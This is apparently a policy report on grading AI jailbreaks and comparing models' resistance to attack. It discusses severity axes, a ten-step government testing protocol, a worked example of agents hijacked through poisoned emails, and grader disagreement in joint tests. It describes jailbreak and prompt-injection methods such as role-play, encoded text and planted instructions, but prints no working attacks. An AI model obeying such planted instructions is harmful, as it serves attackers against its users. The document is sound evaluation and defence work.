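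By November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had proposed a CVSS-style rating system for jailbreaks, according to Ferreira (2026) in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match three of Anthropic's four axes, so the proposal probably developed from the July draft.

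### Who should score a jailbreak

Developers know their own safeguards best, but they also have the most to lose from a high score. Under Anthropic's draft, a developer that scores a jailbreak of its own model can close the matter by finding a capability gain of zero. That finding depends on which other tools the developer counts as available and how many attempts it gives each one, and outsiders may see neither choice.

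People who report jailbreaks already complain about how developers handle their reports. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Adam Gleave and his co-authors write that developers listen to reports but dispute their severity, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release and whose work would benefit from stronger disclosure rules. But the complaint fits what happened in June, when Anthropic received Amazon's report and judged it minor.

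Amazon shows how hard it is to find a neutral scorer in the industry. It reported the jailbreak, has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and is helping to write the scale. The government also has its own interests. Officials were already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models when they ordered the withdrawal of Fable 5 without publishing their evidence. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) described the choice as one between companies with huge commercial incentives and governments that may make high-stakes decisions in secret.

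The think tank CNAS had proposed a government process on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. In CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), Ben Hayum recommends that CAISI and the NSA meet model providers every month to review whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. The two agencies would also run a standing process for new jailbreaks, in which they would reproduce each attack and its variants, test it on models across the industry, assess its severity, share information within the government and decide what to make public.

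Testing variants on many companies' models is the most valuable part of this plan. It would have checked Anthropic's claim about GPT-5.5 and shown whether Amazon's technique worked on harder tasks. CNAS's own four axes overlap with Anthropic's.

| What the scorer assesses | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request the technique works on | Breadth | Universality |
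| How much effort a working attack takes | Ease of weaponization | Partly under diffusion |
| How easily others can get the technique | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| Whether it works for one answer, a conversation or a long agent task | No separate axis | Depth |

The depth axis is a useful addition because an attacker who can hand a whole job to an agent needs much less skill. UK AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5 went from single answers to occasional multi-step tasks in two days. Anthropic's draft could count depth under ease of weaponization, but a scorer might overlook it there.

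CNAS also wants the government's response to match the assessment. The mildest response is to patch the particular jailbreak. Stronger ones are to repair the safeguards more broadly, limit access to users with a verified identity, or withdraw the model from the public. The government can also help protect systems that attackers are likely to target. In June officials asked for a patch or a withdrawal, and then imposed a nationality rule that Anthropic could meet only by withdrawing the models from everyone.

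Under the CNAS proposal, CAISI could still be lenient or face political pressure, because it would score jailbreaks of US models while depending on US developers for early access and answering to the department that imposed the controls. Publishing each score with the test results behind it would let outsiders check for both problems. The proposal also sets no deadline for an assessment, so officials who face an urgent report would still have to decide what to do with the model until the results come in.

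## A protocol for comparisons that policy can rely on

In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic argued over a jailbreak without having agreed beforehand what to test or what result would justify withdrawing a model. An institute can settle these questions in a written protocol before anyone has a result to defend. The protocol below has ten steps, listed in order of use, and is designed to meet the two conditions that Chouldechova and colleagues set for a sound comparison, which are that the target quantities are worth comparing and that each is measured validly.

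### Ten steps

| Step | Error it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the policy question | Using a test of one thing to decide another, such as a jailbreak rate to judge an email agent | Officials commit to a question before they know the answer |
| 2. Name the threat and the deployed system | Testing attackers and products that the decision doesn't concern | The result covers fewer situations |
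| 3. Choose models by a published rule | Picking reference models that flatter one side | The rule may bring in models whose developers object |
| 4. Fix the attack effort, counting rule and grader in advance | Choosing, after the fact, the version that gives the wanted result | Mistakes in the plan are harder to correct |
| 5. Test each model alone and as served | Crediting a model with the effect of its developer's filter | Twice as many runs, and special access to closed models |
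| 6. Have people check a sample of results for every model | A gap that comes from the grader | Skilled labour |
| 7. Report intervals and each model's own results | Mistaking chance for a difference, or hiding a weak model in an average | Duller headlines and unhappy companies |
| 8. Let every developer reply | Faults in the setup, and warning only some companies | A week or two of delay, and lobbying |
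| 9. Have a second institute repeat a part | Results that depend on one team's software | A second team, and more people who see the test items |
| 10. Date the result and set an expiry | Applying an old result to a new product | Regular retesting |

A policy question is usable if it specifies the decision to be made. Testers can work out which attacks, products and settings matter if the question is "Which of these two agents should we buy to sort our email?" They can't if it is "Are Chinese models less safe?", and an official could cite almost any test as an answer to that question.

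The threat description covers what the attacker wants, what they can see and how many tries they get. The system description lists the model's version and host, any compression, the filters, the system prompt and the agent software. The rule for choosing models might be "the most capable model from each of the five developers with the most federal users". That rule would probably have brought Google into CAISI's US reference group.

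Researchers call fixing a method in advance *preregistration*. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the government institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, includes approving a draft report before the evaluators start setting up the model. When the draft has blanks for the numbers, officials must decide before seeing the results what they will write if their own country's models do worse.

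Adaptive attacks can differ between models as long as each model gets the same budget. Testers get better as they work, so they should alternate between models instead of finishing one before starting the next.

Testing a closed model without its filters requires the developer's cooperation. If the developer refuses, the institute should leave that cell empty in the published results rather than fill it with a result for the model with its filters on.

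Every developer gets the same time to reply, such as ten working days, regardless of its country. It can correct errors about the setup but can't veto publication. If it fixes a flaw in the meantime, the institute reports a retest separately and leaves the original result in place.

### A worked comparison

Suppose an agency is choosing between two hypothetical AI agents, Heron and Plover, to sort its email. An outside attacker can send each official only one poisoned email, but can practise beforehand using their own account. The institute therefore counts one try per scenario. To simulate the practice, it tests 500 candidate attacks on each model with a set of development tasks, then uses the best one in the real test.

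The institute needs to know how many malicious tasks to write. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between true rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 95% level, it needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

tasks per model. The agency would change its choice for a gap of ten points, such as 10% against 20%, which requires 196 tasks. The institute writes 200 and places each in a single scenario, so that the results are close to independent. Detecting 10% against 15% would take about 680 tasks. Thirty are enough only for a gap as wide as 10% against 40%.

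The plan allows a ranking only if the 95% interval for the gap excludes zero. The institute runs all 200 tasks on each model, both alone and as served, for 800 runs in total. The grader is a model from a company with no product in the comparison.

Human reviewers who don't know which model they are looking at then check every recorded success and 60 randomly chosen failures in each of the four tests. For Heron as served, the grader records 20 successes, and the reviewers confirm 16. They find one missed hijacking among the 60 failures, which implies about three among all 180. The corrected rate is (16 + 3) / 200, or 9.5%.

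| Test | Recorded by the grader | Confirmed by people | Estimated missed | Corrected rate (95% interval) | Second institute, 50 tasks | Published ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron, as served | 20 (10%) | 16 | 3 | 9.5% (5–14%) | 12% | More resistant |
| Plover, as served | 50 (25%) | 45 | 5 | 25% (18–32%) | 22% | Less resistant |
| Heron, alone | 50 (25%) | 47 | 5 | 26% (19–33%) | 30% | No ranking supported |
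| Plover, alone | 80 (40%) | 56 | 4 | 30% (23–37%) | 26% | No ranking supported |

As served, Plover's rate is 15.5 points higher, with an interval from about 7 to 24 points, so the institute can rank the products. For the models alone, the gap is 4 points, with an interval from about −5 to 13, so the institute should report "no ranking supported". The models may still differ in security, since Heron could be better by up to 13 points.

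Without the human check, the institute would also have ranked the models on their own. The grader recorded hijacking rates of 25% for Heron and 40% for Plover, and the interval for the gap, about 6 to 24 points, excludes zero. But Plover often quoted the planted instruction before declining it, and the grader wrongly counted 24 such answers as hijackings. Plover's filter removes many of these false positives but few real hijackings, because it mostly catches crude instructions that the model would have ignored anyway.

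The second institute's repeat is too small to confirm the ranking by itself, but it could expose a major error, such as a filter the first team left off by mistake.

The agency can now buy Heron, provided Heron also completes ordinary email tasks about as well as Plover. An official can't cite the table to argue that Heron's developer trains safer models. The result expires after 90 days, or earlier if either developer changes its model or filter.

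The 440 human checks would take about 73 hours at ten minutes each. Writing 200 different malicious tasks would probably take longer, but the institute can reuse them.

### What existing guidance covers

On 30 January 2026 CAISI published a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, for organisations that run automated benchmarks. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its three parts cover defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Comments closed on 31 March, and the international network still cited the initial draft in July.

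NIST's draft guide AI 800-2 tells evaluators to document their settings, quantify uncertainty and qualify their claims, and it treats the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks for repeated runs to be a basic requirement. The Princeton researchers run each task five times because an average hides whether an agent always fails on the same tasks. They also want evaluators to report the worst outcomes, since averaging counts a badly formatted answer the same as a deleted database.

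The international network's guide builds on the NIST draft. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guide as the network's first, completed around a meeting in Seoul in July. The network's ten members include the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan and Kenya.

One of its rules is that scoring should always be the same for every model, but prompts may differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do. Applied to security, this supports using one grader for all models while tailoring the attacks to each, which helps with a problem that fixed attack lists create.

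The guide also recommends splitting test items into three sets: a handful for exploring, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final result. These shares are a rule of thumb, and the number of items in each set matters more. With CAISI's 30 malicious cyber requests, this split would leave only six to nine for the final result. CAISI could follow the recommendation with a much larger set. It already did so in part in its hijacking test, which used separate scenarios for development.

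Together the two guides cover stating the question, preregistration, checking graders against human judgments, reporting uncertainty intervals and recording versions. But the network's guide excludes safeguard testing and the interpretation of results, and leaves agent tests mostly to other documents. Governments therefore have better shared guidance for measuring what a model can do than for comparing how easily someone can jailbreak or hijack it.

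NIST has since released a draft that bears more closely on the question in the dispute over Fable 5. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), released on 24 November, covers how to measure *uplift*, which is how much a system adds to what a person could do without it. The draft is open for comment until 22 February.

MLCommons, an industry consortium, has built a benchmark for jailbreaks. Version 0.5 first measures how safely a system answers ordinary hazardous requests, then applies a standard set of attacks such as role-play and encoded text. The same grader scores both rounds, and the difference between the two scores is called the "Resilience Gap". In MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, the average safety score of 39 text models fell by 19.81 percentage points under attack, and 35 of the 39 received a lower safety grade.

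The shared attacks and grader make the results easy to compare, and MLCommons keeps the settings and logs for auditors. But a fixed set of attacks favours developers who have trained against it. Buyers also need the score under attack, because the drop in score can mislead them on its own. A model that falls from 95% to 75% drops 20 points, while one that falls from 60% to 50% drops only 10, although it is less safe both before and during the attack.

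CAISI already follows parts of the protocol. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, it described how it accessed each model, kept its security tests private and reproduced some of the developer's scores to check its setup. But it ran its security and safeguard tests on closed models only as served to users, and on Chinese models only by themselves. The assessment also does not include a rule for choosing models, developers' replies to its findings or an expiry date.

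### When several institutes run the same test

The international network has held three joint testing exercises. The results of the third, on agents, came out alongside a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two groups of tests, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other on hacking ability.

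Singapore ran 156 tasks on fraud and leaks in each of nine languages on two models, and institutes in other countries judged the results in the languages they knew. Because one institute ran all the tasks, this was mainly a test of graders. Depending on the language, people disagreed with one automated grader about whether an agent had behaved safely in 15% to 36% of cases, and with the other in 23% to 41%. In one task, someone asked the agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the graders classified the request as harmless.

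The two automated graders were usually more lenient than people, but both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese. A comparison that tests one model in English and another in Chinese could therefore show a gap caused by the grader. Human annotators also disagreed about how to handle unclear cases, with some forcing a verdict and others marking them as impossible to judge.

Even so, the larger closed model did better than the smaller open one in every language, behaving safely in about 46% of tasks on average, compared with 23%. Seah and colleagues ran each model only once per language, and they warned readers against relying on the exact figures.

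Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on the same hacking benchmarks and then varied one setting at a time. Increasing the number of attempts at each task to about five reduced the uncertainty, but going from five to ten added little. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million hardly improved the results either. Institutes can use findings like these to set the number of attempts and the token limit in advance, although tests of resistance to attack may need more attempts than hacking tests do.

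A later exercise by Singapore and South Korea is better evidence on whether a ranking stays the same when a different institute runs the tests. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) gave three models 12 office tasks that involved confidential data but no attacker. Both countries' institutes used the same tasks, scoring criteria and model grader, but each built its own test software. The table shows the share of runs that met every criterion on the six tasks Singapore designed, with 60 runs per model at each institute.

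| Model | Fully correct, Singapore | Fully correct, Korea | Fully safe, Singapore | Fully safe, Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38.3% | 41.7% | 51.7% | 56.7% |
| B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 100% | 98.3% |
| C | 50.0% | 43.3% | 55.0% | 47.5% |

Model B ranked first for correct work in Singapore, at 58.3%, and last in Korea, at 35.0%. Chance alone would produce a change that large only about once in a hundred times, so the test software probably caused most of it. The institutes set different limits on run length and simulated the user differently, and Korea used live services for some tools that Singapore simulated.

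On safety, model B led by more than 40 points in both laboratories, but models A and C scored close together and their order differed between the two. This is a good reason to require a second laboratory to repeat the comparison before anyone acts on a small gap.

The laboratories also differed in how often an agent got far enough in a task to do harm. On the six Korean tasks, Baek and colleagues could not assess 2.5% of model C's safety criteria in Singapore and 19.1% in Korea, because the agent never reached the relevant step. If an institute counted those cases as safe, an agent's safety score would rise when it failed to get through its tasks.

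Attacks would probably make results harder to repeat, because two teams would also invent different ones. If both laboratories use the same grader, a repeat can't reveal a mistake that the grader makes in both places, so the second institute should grade part of its sample with a different model or with people.

### Secret questions and public methods

Outsiders need to read test requests to judge whether they are harmful and whether a grader scored them correctly. But developers can train on published requests, and publishing working attacks helps attackers. This conflict affects only part of what institutes keep private.

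An institute can publish the number of requests, their subjects, the counting rule, and the graders' names and error rates without revealing any test items. CAISI withheld the number of its biology questions and the names of its graders, but this did little to prevent anyone from training on the questions. The White House withheld more about its voluntary testing framework. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it had not disclosed the document, the metrics or the starting date. Developers might tune a model to a known metric, but a metric that outsiders cannot examine is a poor basis for a public decision.

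For the test items themselves, the usual remedy is a sealed set that developers don't see before the test. NIST adopted this approach in July 2026 with its AI Technology Evaluation (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The programme starts with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

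A sealed set doesn't stay sealed for long if institutes use it on closed models, because the requests pass through the developer's servers. An institute can limit the damage by sending each item to such a server only once, or by getting the developer's binding promise not to keep the requests. Such a promise is harder to enforce against a company in another country.

Sealing also lets an institute change the questions without anyone noticing. To rule this out, the institute can publish a *cryptographic hash* of the file before testing. The hash is a short code computed from the file's contents, and in practice nobody can alter the file without changing the code. When the institute later releases the file, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches the published one.

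Releasing part of the test set after each round gives critics real examples to inspect and helps institutes detect whether developers train on the test. If a model's attack success rate is 5% on the released items and 30% on new sealed items of similar difficulty, its developer has probably trained on the released ones. Institutes have to keep writing replacements for what they release, and they should permanently hold back the most dangerous requests.

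Outside auditors can check what the public can't see. They would sign confidentiality agreements, read a random sample of requests and transcripts, regrade them and publish the error rates they find. Researchers at Princeton University argued that transcripts are essential for judging safety, because an agent can break a rule on the way to an acceptable final answer. The auditors would need security clearance for some subjects, and few qualified people have no ties to a developer. The institute shouldn't be the only body that chooses or pays them, because it could then replace any who criticise it.

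The best arrangement probably combines public methods, sealed items with a published hash, a yearly release of harmless or outdated items, and auditors to check the rest. An institute that can afford only one of these should start by publishing its methods, which costs almost nothing.

### How much proof each decision needs

Officials can make two mistakes. They can act on a claim that is false, at cost W, or fail to act on one that is true, at cost M. If the claim has probability p, acting is the better choice when pM > (1 − p)W, which means

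p > W / (W + M).

A single standard of proof would be too strict for some decisions and too lax for others, as two hypothetical cases show. If missing a real danger does four times as much harm as issuing a mistaken warning, a 20% probability of danger is enough to justify the warning. If a mistaken ban does nine times as much harm as failing to impose a needed one, officials should be 90% sure the ban is needed before imposing it.

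A *consumer warning* takes little effort to issue and is easy to withdraw. One careful, dated test of the product people use, with checked grading, can support a warning that strangers can hijack it through email. Officials need a ranking only to warn that the product is worse than its competitors. To warn about a whole country's models, they would need results for several of that country's developers.

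A *procurement rule* depends on a comparison, because an agency that rejects one product has to use another. The test should use the agency's own settings, filters and tasks. NIST's agreement with the General Services Administration gives agencies a way to get such tests. A result like the one for Heron and Plover is enough for a single contract. A government-wide rule affects far more money and many different uses, so a second institute should first repeat the comparison, and the tests should cover more than one kind of work.

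A *market restriction* needs stronger evidence. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can also ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk if its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The Act lets it appoint independent experts for that evaluation.

To restrict a model, the Commission needs to find that it poses a serious risk in absolute terms. The law doesn't require the model to be worse than its rivals, and showing that it ranks last would not be enough, since the last of five safe models is still safe. The Commission should still test similar models to make sure that it isn't singling out one company. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires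 evaluations to be valid and reproducible. The Commission could hardly restrict a product on weaker evidence than that, so it should follow all ten steps.

The case for an *export order* depends on what foreign users would gain from the model that they can't get elsewhere. Refusal rates and jailbreak rates don't measure this. Officials need to compare the jailbroken model with the tools already available, as the capability-gain axis of Anthropic's severity scale does. If they have to act before that comparison exists, they could impose a pause that ends automatically after, say, seven days unless government testers reproduce the jailbreak and show that it unlocks something other models don't offer. A lasting order should meet almost the same standard as a market restriction, because it does similar damage to the developer and its customers.

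### Whether the protocol is too slow

Developers replace their leading models every few months, and CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 took at least 22 days. A critic could object that a report following all ten steps, however good, would come out after people had stopped using the model.

Most of the work doesn't depend on the model, however. An institute can write the policy question, the selection rule, the tasks and the draft report before a release, and use them for many models. For each new model, it has to run the tests, check the grading, wait for the developers' replies and arrange the partial repeat. Four people could do the 440 checks in the Heron and Plover example in about two and a half working days, and the second institute can work while the developers prepare their replies, so three to four weeks is a realistic target.

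Officials who can't wait that long can have a provisional result within days, based on publicly available attacks on the deployed product. The institute should label the result as provisional, list the steps it skipped and publish no ranking unless the gap between models is very large. The provisional result should expire when the full one appears or after a month, whichever comes first.

A delay of a few weeks also does less harm than an error, because officials use these results for months. CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, and two House committee chairmen were still citing "federal testing" of Chinese models in April 2026.

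The objection is strongest for closed models whose developers change the filters every week. A full comparison of such products may be out of date before the replies arrive. An institute can run a small sealed test of perhaps 50 tasks every month and withdraw the full result if the rate has clearly changed. With 50 tasks, it would notice a rise from 10% to 40% but could easily miss a rise from 10% to 15%. The problem is much smaller for open-weight models, since a downloaded copy doesn't change.
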